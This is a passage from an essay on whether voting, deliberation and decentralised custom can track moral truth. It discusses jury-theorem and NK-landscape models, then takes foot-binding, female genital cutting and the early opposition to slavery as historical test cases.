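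Goodin and Spiekermann defend the competence assumption mainly by arguing that voters need only do better than random. They find it hard to see how people in general could do worse, but the town that fears lepers shows how they could on particular questions. Goodin and Spiekermann accept that prejudice lowers competence, but expect democracy to reduce its influence because a wide franchise brings in different kinds of voters. This helps if enough voters escape the prejudice. With the figures above, the majority in a huge electorate is right once slightly more than half of the voters have a competence of 0.6 rather than 0.4, but below that point it is as wrong as before. Letting the lepers vote would be fair, but it would not change the result if there were few of them.

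Another defence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter repeats, is that systematic error is unstable, because people who notice they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments. That is plausible for someone who bets on horses and keeps losing, but people with a moral prejudice seldom get such clear evidence that they are wrong.

The repaired theorem better answers the argument from disagreement. Suppose that on each question, each country independently has a 30% chance of a prejudice common among its voters, so its majority is right 70% of the time. Any two countries will disagree on 42% of questions, even though voters are competent on most of them. Widespread disagreement is therefore evidence against majorities being nearly infallible, but not against their usually being right.

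There is also a partial answer if correctness depends on what the majority wants. Dietrich and Spiekermann report an argument that voters can be mistaken about their own preferences, but that a large group is still likely to find what most of its members really prefer if each votes on his own preference. In a referendum, this removes the conflict between competence and sincerity. The argument is less helpful for legislators, whose motives are mixed, and it shows that voting can find moral truth only if moral truth is whatever the majority prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* allows for a less crude view, on which a society constructs moral facts, as long as it does so before the vote.

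The theorem is therefore useful for moral decisions in which people share the relevant values but disagree about facts, such as whether a law would save lives. It offers much less support when a whole society has learned the same wrong value, which is when finding moral truth matters most.

### Adding discussion before the vote

In Condorcet's original theorem, discussion has no useful role, because a large group is nearly infallible without it and talking may make the votes less independent. In the repaired theorem, whatever people hear in discussion becomes part of the problem they face, so discussion helps if it raises their competence on that problem.

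*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2024) models how this could happen. Each person holds some pieces of evidence, which may include arguments as well as facts, and votes for the option that this evidence supports on balance. In discussion, people share some of their evidence and absorb some of what others share.

Dietrich and Spiekermann identify three ways in which voting without discussion wastes evidence. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are on a hospital committee deciding whether to keep a ban on visitors. Anna and Ben have both read that the wards are short of nurses. Ben has also seen the infection figures. Carla knows that relatives used to help patients eat. If they vote without talking, the shortage of nurses influences two votes and every other fact only one, so the committee gives too much weight to evidence that most members have. Ben knows more than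 the others, but his vote counts the same. And nobody can combine the shortage with what Carla knows and realise that some patients may go hungry without visitors.

Discussion can reduce all three failures. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, a group can at best judge as well as one person who had all the evidence. With five pieces of evidence of a certain quality, that person would be right about 87% of the time. Without discussion, Dietrich and Spiekermann can guarantee that a growing group approaches this limit only if each member starts with at least about an 87% chance of holding each piece. With discussion, a 20% chance is enough, provided that members absorb 85% of what others share and newcomers keep contributing.

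They also find four situations in which discussion makes the majority less accurate:

- Each person starts with different evidence.
- People are very bad at sharing evidence but very good at absorbing it.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

In each case, discussion makes the group overcount widespread evidence. When everyone starts with a different piece, for example, each piece counts once until some spread further than others. When people share badly but absorb well, the few pieces anyone manages to explain reach everybody and outweigh the rest. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that discussion should involve a lot of sharing and not favour some kinds of evidence over others, though it may favour some people.

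Pennington stressed tacit knowledge, which is one kind of evidence that is hard to share. The model gives him some support, because a committee may give too much weight to whatever its members can easily put into words. But the model does not show that people should avoid discussion, because discussion still helps in many other conditions, and a vote without it also wastes tacit knowledge.

However, the model assumes that each piece of evidence favours the correct option on average. This is how it represents moral truth, and the assumption is generous. In the town that fears lepers, much of what people would tell each other about lepers is false, and sharing it would make things worse.

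### When only dissenters speak

In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, people share evidence whether or not they agree with the majority. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, assume people speak up only to correct what they think is a mistake. After each vote, those who disagree with the majority disclose all their evidence for their own side. Everyone takes it into account and votes again, until nobody has anything to add. The better option is the one with more pieces of evidence in its favour. This is a crude stand-in for moral truth, since one serious harm can outweigh many small conveniences.

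In their smallest example, five pieces of evidence favour option A and four favour option B, so A is better. Three people hold three pieces each. The first two each have two pieces for A and one for B, so they vote for A. The third has one for A and two for B, and votes for B. The majority is right, but the third person disagrees and discloses both pieces for B, which are new to the others. Each of the others now has two pieces for A and three for B, so they switch, and the group unanimously chooses B, the worse option. Discussion ends because nobody disagrees. The first two people never mention their evidence for A. They saw no need to while they were in the majority, and now they favour B.

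The same thing can happen in a very large group. Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for A and 40 for B, and each person starts with an odd number of them drawn at random. Before any discussion, a majority for A is almost certain, as in Condorcet's theorem. But a large group also contains many people who happened to draw more evidence for B, and between them they almost certainly hold all 40 pieces for it. They disagree with the majority, so they disclose everything. What happens next depends on how much each person knew at the start:

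- **39 pieces or fewer.** Nobody has enough evidence for A to outweigh the 40 pieces for B. Everyone votes for B, and discussion ends.
- **41 to 63 pieces.** Most people switch to B, but a few hold more than 40 pieces for A and do not. They are now the minority, so they disclose all 60 pieces for A, and the whole group returns to the right answer.
- **69 pieces or more.** Most people know enough to keep voting for A throughout.

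In Bauer and Haret's model, a large group of people who each know a little would almost certainly be right if they voted separately, but almost certainly wrong if they voted after discussion. Bauer and Haret admit that this case is probably more realistic than the ones in which everyone begins with a large share of the evidence. Their simulations suggest that the group usually ends up right if evidence for the better option is somewhat harder to find, because that option's supporters then start out as a minority and are the ones who speak.

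Their model leaves out strategic behaviour and the possibility that people reject what they hear. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people in the majority stay silent, which may be less true of a formal debate than of a casual conversation. They conclude from the model that discussions should allow as many rounds of reply as people need, but this would not help in the worst case, where everyone already agrees after one round. It would help more to have people on both sides present their evidence before anyone knows which side is winning.

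## Models of search: do many separate communities find better norms than one?

The voting models start with two options, but someone has to come up with those options first, and social rules can be combined in an enormous number of ways. Defenders of undirected processes argue that many communities, each living by its own rules, will search these combinations better than a single deliberating body could. Researchers model this search by giving every combination a score that stands in for moral truth. They usually invent the scores or draw them at random.

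### Rugged landscapes

Suppose a fishing village must decide whether to limit each family's catch, inspect returning boats, and fine people for taking too much. Its choices can be written in that order as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 100 means a limit without inspections or fines. A limit alone helps a little, because most families respect it. Inspections without fines are a nuisance, and fines without inspections fall on whoever the neighbours dislike. All three together preserve the fish stock.

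| Rules | Score | Best single change | Where the village stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 5 | to 100 | 100, with 7 |
| 001 | 4 | to 101 | 111, with 9 |
| 010 | 4 | to 110 | 111, with 9 |
| 011 | 3 | to 111 | 111, with 9 |
| 100 | 7 | none | 100, with 7 |
| 101 | 6 | to 111 | 111, with 9 |
| 110 | 6 | to 111 | 111, with 9 |
| 111 | 9 | none | 111, with 9 |

If a village starts with no rules and always makes the best single change, it adopts the limit and then stops at a score of 7, because adding inspections or fines alone would lower its score to 6. Six of the eight starting points lead to a score of 9. A village that starts with the worst rules, 011, is one change away from the best rules.

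Theorists picture the combinations as places and the scores as heights. In a rugged landscape, many places are higher than all their neighbours without being the highest. The biologist Stuart Kauffman built the standard model of such landscapes, the NK model, to study genes. N is the number of components (here, rules), each of which can be on or off, and K is the number of other components that affect what each one contributes. If K is 0, the effect of each rule doesn't depend on the others, and a society that makes one improvement at a time will reach the best combination. If K is N − 1, changing one rule produces a score unrelated to the old one. A combination then has a 1 in N + 1 chance of scoring higher than all its neighbours, so 20 rules produce about 50,000 local peaks among roughly a million combinations.

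A parliament could escape the local peak at 100 by adopting inspections and fines in one law, whereas custom tends to change one habit at a time. To that extent, a rugged landscape favours deliberation. But with 20 rules there are 190 possible pairs of changes and 4,845 sets of four, and the more rules a law changes at once, the harder its effects are to predict.

### Gaus's case against a single ideal

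The political philosopher Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, applied the rugged landscape to justice. He argued that only people in a diverse society can hope to learn what a perfectly just society would be like, and that a diverse society could never agree to pursue a single ideal. Gaus (2018) restated the argument in reply to his critics, citing fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules of real institutions depend so strongly on one another that changing one may lead to a very different outcome.

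In Gaus's example, a society decides each of four matters, such as incomes and the supply of public goods, by markets, bureaucracies or democratic votes, which gives 81 possible arrangements. Its present arrangement scores 50 for justice, and some of its members believe that a democratic form of socialism would score 100. Putting public goods to a vote would bring the society closer to their ideal, but justice might fall to 40 because rich people would sway the votes. Letting officials set incomes might raise justice to 60, but would move the society further from the ideal. Accepting the loss makes sense only if these members are right that their ideal would score 100. Gaus thinks people can reliably judge only arrangements close to their own, and would almost certainly change their minds about the ideal as they approached it.

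A society with many views of justice can escape some of these traps, because people who classify rules differently see different options as close. In the fishing village, most people may think of inspections and fines as separate questions and see nothing better near 100. Someone who thinks of both as "enforcement" sees 111 as one step away. Gaus concluded, to his surprise, that people who want above all to get justice right must live with people who get it wrong, and learn from them.

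Gaus also saw that the more a perspective differs from ours, the more it might teach us, but the less sense it makes to us. He imagines a radical atheist and an evangelical Christian who each think the other deranged. The Christian will talk to a Catholic scientist, who will talk to a broadminded secular scientist, who will talk to the atheist, so the two may learn from each other indirectly. But each person in the chain passes on only what he finds sensible, so the strangest ideas are likely to be lost along the way.

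Gaus therefore defends diversity within overlapping networks rather than separate communities. He thinks that people who withdraw to live among the like-minded lose the disagreement that could have corrected them. When networks overlap, a professor can hold her students to strict standards of evidence without berating her pastor for a loose sermon. A new norm can begin in one network and spread, as the sexual norms of students did in the 1960s. The same generation could not change the rules of property in this way, because strangers who deal with one another need to share those rules. Gaus considers democratic legislation indispensable for reforming such basic rules, although he thinks social movements can also shift them by exploiting their ambiguity, as when people gradually widened what counts as violence against a child.

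Undirected search works best for rules that a few people can adopt while their neighbours carry on as before. Many of the worst moral errors have involved rules that bound everyone, so this limit considerably strengthens the case for deliberation.

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon makes a related case for diversity, in which people who see the world differently bargain over the rules they share. Suppose one faction in the village without rules wants a limit with inspections, and another wants a limit with fines. Each package would raise the score from 5 to 6. If each faction grants the other its demand, the village adopts all three rules and reaches 9. But neither faction had evaluated the three rules together, and if the rules had interacted badly, the same bargain would have made everyone worse off.

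### How much communities should copy one another

If villages start at random points in the table, a single village has a 75% chance of reaching 9, and the chance that at least one of three does so is about 98%. The others can then copy that village. This advantage disappears if all the villages start from the same place, as communities with a common religion or legal tradition may do. For example, if all three start at 000, they all stop at 7.

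The timing of copying also matters. Suppose three villages start at 000, 001 and 010, and each makes its best change once a year. After a year they score 7, 6 and 6. If the second and third now copy the first, all three are stuck at 7. If they instead make their own changes for another year, both reach 9 and the first can copy them.

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated networks of agents searching an NK landscape. Each agent copied its most successful contact, or tried a small change of its own if no contact was doing better. Well-connected networks improved faster at first, but poorly connected ones found better solutions in the end because they kept more variety for longer. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, note that later work on models of science found such benefits from sparse communication only when the problem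 is especially hard. How agents copy also matters. Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, showed by simulation that a group can do better when its members adopt a randomly chosen solution that beats their own than when they always adopt the best one they know of.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 online experiments in 2012 in which groups of 16 people searched for a high score in a problem designed to have misleading lower peaks. As expected, groups that shared information did better than people searching alone, but well-connected groups beat poorly connected ones. Mason and Watts explained this by the players' choices about when to explore and when to copy, which varied with the network and the payoffs. Lazer and Friedman's agents, by contrast, followed the same rule in every network.

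Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found the opposite in 2016, using a task in which players built on earlier discoveries. In fully connected groups, everyone copied the most successful members, and their solutions became alike. Partly connected groups of the same size kept pursuing several approaches, and some of these groups combined them into complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

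The tasks may explain much of the difference. Separation helps when groups can later combine their discoveries, and it matters less when they only have to find one good spot. Norms that depend on each other are probably more like Derex and Boyd's task. But in both experiments the players quickly learned a score that nobody disputed. A community may need decades to learn what a change in its marriage customs has done, and its members may still disagree about whether the result is good.

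### Can diverse groups beat able ones?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, compared two ways of choosing a team. Their simulated solvers searched 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved ahead by one of these steps whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. The next solver started from that point, and the team finished when no solver could find a higher value.

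With steps of up to 12, a team of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, while a team of ten solvers picked at random averaged 94.5. The best solvers had similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The gap shrank in teams of 20, where the best solvers averaged 93.8 and the random ones 94.7.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore has used to argue for democracy. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, replied that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. She illustrated the corrected version with six solvers. None of them always finds the best point, but wherever one gets stuck short of it, another can improve. If you draw 50 solvers at random, with repeats allowed, you almost certainly get all six kinds, which together always find the best point. If you draw 10,000 and keep the best 50, you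 almost certainly get 50 copies of the best solver, who sometimes fails. The random team wins because the other team consists of identical solvers, a situation that an employer choosing among real applicants doesn't face.

Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, so she attributed the original result to randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that her point about randomness is important. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends diversity as the explanation and calls for clearer ways of measuring it. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023) removes the clones and some other assumptions, and proves a similar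 theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

The modest point that survives is that people with the same blind spots can do little to correct one another. This matters for moral questions, where a panel of the most highly trained ethicists might share a blind spot. The theorem itself is harder to apply to them. As Romaniega points out, it assumes that all solvers agree on the value of every option and never make a solution worse. A random team large enough to include every kind of solver therefore always agrees unanimously on the right answer, but people arguing about abortion do not reach such agreement.

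### From scores to morals

None of these models explains where moral scores come from. In *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, the political theorist David Wiens (2017) objects that Gaus assumes a measure of justice and says almost nothing about how to justify a score. Gaus replied that he left this out on purpose. Each perspective supplies its own scores, and his model does not sort perspectives into good and bad. So a successful search shows only that people have come closer to justice as they already understood it. If a community's view of justice ignores foreigners, it may learn through the search to serve its citizens better while still mistreating foreigners.

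Communities with different values may not agree on which of them is stuck. Suppose a second village considers searching a neighbour's boat a serious insult and takes 3 points off any combination that includes inspections. For this village, 111 scores 6 and 100 scores 7, so 100, the trap in the first table, is now the best arrangement. If the second village followed the first's advice to adopt all three rules, it would be worse off by its own standards, and the model gives no way to tell whose standards are right.

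Michelini and Osorio built an NK model of scientists whose standards may differ. For each part of a solution, there is a set probability that all agents score it alike; otherwise they split into groups that score it differently. Communities with mixed standards did best when members shared everything they had tried, including what they had rejected, because a solution that failed for one agent could suit another. Under some conditions, moderately mixed communities ended up more satisfied than uniform ones. This suggests that communities with different values should tell each other about their failed customs as well as their successful ones. But Michelini and Osorio measure success by how well each agent's solution meets that agent's own standards. That is reasonable for climate scientists with different aims, but as a measure of moral progress it would count a slaveholding town that met its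 own standards as a success.

More communities can even make the outcome worse when they copy the richest instead of the fairest. If each has a 5% chance of discovering some very profitable form of forced labour, a single community will probably not find it, but the chance that at least one of 50 does is 92%. The rest then copy it. If people could recognise the fairest arrangement and wanted to copy it, the same process would spread that instead.

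The models also leave out the harm that bad norms do to the people living under them. In the example of the three villages, the second and third would have scored 7 a year earlier if they had copied the first at once. To reach 9, they had to stay at 6 for another year. If each step took a generation instead of a year, the people who lived with the lower score would be dead before anyone benefited. Adults may accept such a sacrifice for their descendants, but children who grow up under the rules did not agree to the trial and usually cannot leave.

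## The historical record: harmful customs that lasted for centuries

Critics of tradition often cite foot-binding in China and female genital cutting, which is most common in parts of Africa. Both customs lasted for centuries although no authority designed them, and mothers who loved their daughters passed them on. Harm to the people who live under the custom, most of them young girls, serves here as a stand-in for moral truth. Hardly anyone who knows about the injuries now denies that they are bad, so this measure is less disputed here than it would be for arranged marriage.

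### Foot-binding

A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. The political scientist Gerry Mackie writes in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that the pain was extreme for the first six to ten years. He lists ulcers, gangrene and paralysis among the complications, and cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analyses interviews in which 24% of elderly women with bound feet recalled an infection. This figure leaves out any girl who died of one. Some families used a milder method that broke the toes but not the arch.

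Chinese foot-binding probably began in the tenth or eleventh century among dancers or concubines at the imperial palace. Court families copied it, then the upper classes, then most of the population. As the custom spread, bound feet became smaller, until women could no longer dance. By 1835 it affected between half and four-fifths of women, depending on the place. Most of the exceptions were poor women whose families needed them in the fields or workshops.

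China's Manchu rulers banned foot-binding in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847, but both bans failed. Influential scholars condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect. It then ended within about a generation. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures probably describe girls rather than all women, since a woman whose arch had broken could never fully unbind her feet.

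### The marriage trap

Mackie argues that foot-binding lasted because no family could safely give it up alone. The table below gives one family's payoff when it seeks a marriage for its child. The numbers are invented, but they follow a model of genital cutting in Efferson, Vogt and colleagues' *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. A marriage adds 10 to the family's payoff, and binding a daughter's feet subtracts 4, which includes her pain. A match succeeds only if both families follow the same custom.

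| | Other family binds | Other family does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| **This family binds** | 6 | −4 |
| **This family does not bind** | 0 | 10 |

If every family binds its daughters' feet, each gets 6. A family that stops alone gets 0, because nobody will marry its daughter. Every family would get 10 if they all stopped together, but none gains by stopping first. The custom therefore lasts even if neighbours never punish anyone for abandoning it.

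If families meet at random and a quarter of them have stopped binding, a family that binds can expect 3.5 (three-quarters of 10, minus 4), while one that doesn't can expect 2.5, so those who stopped have reason to start again. If 35% have stopped, the expected payoffs are reversed and the other families have reason to stop too. The tipping point is 30%. The same model explains why the custom resisted change for so long and why it could collapse so fast.

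Mackie thinks that reformers pushed China past such a tipping point. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it meant that unbound daughters could find husbands. Chinese reformers took up the method, and a society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Reformers also publicised the harm and pointed out that the rest of the world did not bind feet. In the model, this makes the pledges easier to organise, because if families come to see the harm of binding as 6 instead of 4, the tipping point falls from 30% to 20%.

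Mackie compares the end of foot-binding to Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, at five o'clock one Sunday morning in 1967. Even if every Swede had preferred the right, drivers could not have switched one at a time. If families were stuck with foot-binding in the same way, they needed to talk and make promises to one another to end it, and leaving the custom alone would have prolonged it.

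### Marriage or work?

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*. They draw on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women in rural China and argue that foot-binding made small girls sit still and do handwork that their families needed to sell. In Yunnan province, the odds were 4.5 to 1 that a girl who did handwork for income had bound feet, according to Harvard Gazette's *Unraveling a brutal custom* (2011). Bossen told CNN (2017) that the custom died out only when manufactured cloth and foreign imports destroyed the value of this work.

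One woman whom Bossen and Gates quote was seven when her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, telling her that they were too big and that no one would want her. When they got home, her mother sat her down to spin thread. Her account fits both explanations, so distinguishing between them requires evidence about where and when families stopped binding feet.

If Mackie is right, foot-binding should have ended abruptly among families who intermarried, and campaigns should have helped end it. If Bossen and Gates are right, it should have ended place by place as factory thread arrived. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips tested Bossen and Gates's explanation using interviews with 7,683 women from 12 inland provinces. Across eleven of the provinces, girls who made goods for sale were about 1.24 times as likely as others to have had their feet bound. In Sichuan, they were 1.05 times as likely.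 Girls who had heard of a government ban were no less likely to have had bound feet. Many women recalled unbinding their feet to avoid a fine and binding them again later.

These results give the labour explanation only modest support. The link with paid handwork was robust in Sichuan but became uncertain in the other provinces when the researchers resampled their data. In those provinces, the coefficients imply that having a mother with bound feet multiplied a girl's odds of having bound feet by about six, compared with about 1.6 for paid handwork. The link with mothers could reflect belief, or simply that a mother had to know how to bind feet. If families bound girls' feet to keep them at the spinning wheel, we would expect those girls to have spun more. In a subset of 137 women, those with bound feet had spun neither more nor less cotton per day than the others, although they apparently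 had spun more in some counties.

The evidence on marriage is also mixed. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) summarises an earlier survey in Sichuan in which 34% of women with bound feet married into a better-off family, against 30% of other women. This is a much smaller advantage than the payoff table implies. But these women married while the custom was collapsing, when families had less reason to insist on it, so the survey is weak evidence about 1800. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips note that women continued to believe that binding led to better marriages. Even if mistaken, such a belief can keep families in the trap when testing it means risking a daughter's future.

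Gates also objected that the women she interviewed almost never remembered any campaign against binding. Mackie replied that reformers could have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite. The surveys cannot settle this for the coastal cities, where binding ended decades earlier and few women whose feet had been bound were still alive to interview. Campaigns, bans and textile mills all reached those cities at about the same time.

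Taiwan offers a better test because its Japanese colonial government kept detailed records. The share of adult women with bound feet fell from about 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, while sugarcane farming, which used far more female labour than rice, was booming. To compare townships, Cheng and colleagues used railways that sugar companies had built only to carry cane. These railways should have affected foot-binding only through their effect on cane farming. Where the share of land under cane was one standard deviation higher, the share of women who had unbound their feet was 18.9 percentage points higher.

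The government also banned binding in 1915 and, according to Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024), forced about 63% of women with bound feet to unbind them. An island-wide ban may explain much of the overall decline, but it cannot easily explain why binding fell more in cane townships. Cheng and colleagues also say that campaigns had already discouraged many parents from binding young girls' feet before 1905. So cane better explains why grown women unbound their feet than why mothers stopped binding their daughters' feet.

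The same study found evidence for the marriage explanation. The Hakka, a minority who did not bind feet, often intermarried with the Hoklo majority, who did. Fewer Hoklo women had bound feet in places with more Hakka, where a girl with natural feet had more possible husbands. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) likewise finds that both motives influenced how binding spread. Binding was more common where men had greater chances of social mobility, which made women compete harder for husbands, and less common where women's labour was more valuable.

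Marriage probably explains better than work why nearly everyone practised foot-binding, but work explains much of where and when people stopped. In both explanations, girls' suffering has little effect on whether the custom survives. If factory cloth ended foot-binding, Chinese villages resemble the town that condemned child labour only after machines had made employing children unprofitable. If pledges ended it, people had to argue about the harm and agree to act together.

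### Female genital cutting

Female genital cutting ranges from pricking the clitoral hood to infibulation, which removes tissue and closes the wound to leave only a small opening. It has no documented health benefit and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Efferson and colleagues cite an estimate that fifteen-year-old girls in six African countries would together lose nearly 130,000 years of life because of complications it causes in pregnancy and childbirth. In 2015 the science journalist Rasha Dewedar reported a World Health Organization estimate that more than 125 million living girls and women had undergone it in the 29 countries where it is concentrated.

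Mackie thought that female genital cutting was the same kind of trap. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women wanted to abolish the custom, yet 66% planned to have their daughters cut. Among the men, 58% wanted to abolish it and half planned to have their daughters cut. Mackie called this mismatch a sure sign of a bad convention. He also reported that infibulation was spreading in Sudan, where poorer families adopted it to make their daughters marriageable to higher-status newcomers.

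Mackie recommended pledges like those in China. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal, who had never heard of his theory, had already invented one. The first success was in the village of Malicounda, and neighbouring villages deliberated and made pledges of their own. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on the idea. Their workers try to persuade enough families in a community to stop, then hold a festival where those families declare their decision publicly, hoping that the rest will follow.

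Efferson and colleagues (2015) pointed out that nobody had clearly shown that cutting behaves like such a trap. The model in the table predicts that communities should end up with nearly all families cutting or nearly none. The researchers tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, with about 2,300 girls who were starting primary school. Because parents may lie about cutting, they looked for henna on the girls' feet. Families there almost always apply it when a girl is cut, and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl during the usual school medical examination whether she had been "purified", the local term.

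Only one community had a cutting rate of 100%, and none had a rate of zero. The other rates were spread in between, with no gap separating high-rate communities from low-rate ones. A statistical model in which every community had its own rate fitted the data far better than one with two types of community.

A single community might still contain two groups that rarely intermarry, one that cuts and one that doesn't. The researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and others said no. The researchers then extended their model to let families form separate marriage pools and differ in whether they insisted on a match, but it still did not produce a stable mixture. They also gave 2,260 adults a test that measures how quickly people associate pictures of cut and uncut girls with pleasant or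 unpleasant words. Two competing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed one cluster.

This is strong evidence against the simple trap in Gezira. Efferson and colleagues stress that it does not show marriage is irrelevant, since some families everywhere said matching mattered to them. The model also assumes that cutting is equally bad for every family. If some families value cutting for itself while others dread it, a stable mixture is possible even when all of them care about marriage. A study at a single moment might also observe communities that are moving from one extreme to the other.

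Efferson and colleagues suggest that some families may believe that their religion requires cutting, or that it makes a girl properly feminine. Such families would not be waiting for others to stop. In an article from the University of Zurich, Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, warns that public declarations may only bring together families already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest. But the study did not test any programme, as Efferson told Dewedar, so it does not show that declarations fail.

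If Mackie is right, many parents already know that the custom is bad and only need a way to abandon it together. If families like those in Gezira cut their daughters because they think it is right, they have learned a mistaken moral belief from custom, and a pledge will not help until someone changes their minds.

### Useful customs that look pointless

Defenders of tradition can reply that outsiders are poor judges of customs. A newcomer who skips the local practice of soaking a root, for example, may poison himself. Foot-binding is partly an example of such misjudgment. The reformer Liang Qichao helped spread the view that women with bound feet were parasites. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that these women had done valuable work, and that in some counties girls spun more per day than enslaved girls using similar tools on Thomas Jefferson's plantations around 1800. A poor family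 could sell that thread when its crops failed.

Critics were wrong to call footbinding economically irrational, and banning it without replacing the income might have left some families hungry. But the benefit came from the girls' spinning, and there is some thin evidence that girls with natural feet spun just as much. If that is right, families could have had the same thread without breaking their daughters' toes.

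It would help to have a way to tell useful customs, such as soaking roots, from harmful ones, such as foot-binding, without an outside moral judgment. Age doesn't work, since foot-binding lasted about a thousand years. Neither does voluntary adoption, because families chose to copy both foot-binding and infibulation. Approval by those who have experienced the custom is little better. According to a 2019 Taipei Times review of a book on foot-binding in Taiwan and north-eastern China, women were mortified at what unbinding would do to their prestige and marriage prospects. Sudanese women told one interviewer that they urinated normally, but when she asked how long it took, they said about fifteen minutes. They had been cut as children and had nothing to compare it with.

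The Somali survey suggests a better way to identify a harmful custom. If most people would abolish a custom together but follow it alone, they condemn it by their own standards, and an outsider can learn this by asking them. This test works for customs that people follow only because others do. It misses customs that people sincerely endorse, as some families in Gezira seem to, and customs that benefit their followers by harming others, as slavery did. It also relies on the answers of parents and students, although the person harmed most is a child.

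We could instead ask whether the people who decide on a custom are the ones who suffer from it. Foot-binding fails this test, but so does vaccination, since parents decide and children feel the needle. To tell them apart, we have to make a moral judgment about whether the child gains enough to justify the pain. That judgment need not rely on foreign values. According to a Chinese saying, a mother could not love both her daughter and her daughter's feet, so people inside the custom already saw the pain as a harm. Many of them did not know that girls elsewhere grew up, married and had children without bound feet.

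### What terrible cases can show

Foot-binding was widespread for centuries in a large and sophisticated society, and it crippled the people it affected, so a custom's survival does not prove that it is good. Hayek did not claim otherwise, but he did want to give established rules the benefit of the doubt. Whether they deserve it depends on how often old customs are harmful, which we cannot estimate from two customs that writers chose because they are terrible.

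Suppose a society has a thousand old customs, of which twenty are cruel. A critic could fill a book with those twenty, and a defender could fill another with twenty wise ones, but neither would find that 2% of the customs are cruel. Useful customs, such as a village's way of sharing its well, are also easy to overlook because nobody campaigns against them. But we may never hear of customs so harmful that the groups holding them died out. A fair estimate of how many customs are harmful would need a list drawn up before anyone knew which ones were, and an agreed way of measuring harm to everyone affected, including children.

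Deliberate decisions about these customs also have a mixed record. The Manchu court condemned foot-binding more than two centuries before the custom ended. But when Catholic missionaries in seventeenth-century Egypt forbade their converts to cut girls, male converts refused to marry uncut women and went back to the Coptic Church. The Vatican ordered an investigation, and the investigators accepted a false claim about Egyptian women's anatomy and decided that cutting was justified because it helped women marry.

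## The historical record: how slavery came to be condemned

Slavery lasted far longer than foot-binding, and its end is a better test of how moral views improve because almost everyone now accepts the result. The judgment of later generations serves here as a stand-in for moral truth. Virtually every country now treats slavery as illegal and a great injustice (The University Record, 2014).

Later generations, however, grew up with the winning view. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, therefore asked how we can know that people learned something when they turned against slavery, without assuming that our present beliefs are right. One answer is that enslaved people, who knew slavery best, rejected it at the time. They ran away, founded hidden settlements and sometimes killed their owners, even though they could lose an ear or an arm for much lesser offenses.

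People can reject their own enslavement without rejecting slavery, though. The historian Christopher Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours about some West African princes who traded in slaves, were themselves captured and ended up in the Americas. They got home by way of England and went straight back to trading slaves.

### From acceptance to abolition

Greeks, Romans, Vikings and people across much of Africa and Asia kept or sold slaves. Many were uneasy about it. Roman legal thinkers held that slavery was contrary to natural law but allowed by the customs of nations. Christians and Muslims mostly agreed not to enslave members of their own faith, but they allowed the enslavement of others. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the peoples it had conquered in the Americas, and the Crown set some limits on their treatment.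 But Brown knows of no movement before the eighteenth century that aimed to end slavery everywhere.

The Quakers, a small Protestant denomination, came closest to starting one. From the 1680s, some of them argued that slavery required violence, which conflicted with their pacifism, and that it encouraged wealth and pride. Quakers had no priests who could declare these dissenters unorthodox, so the argument continued for decades. By the 1770s, Quakers in Pennsylvania no longer allowed members to own slaves.

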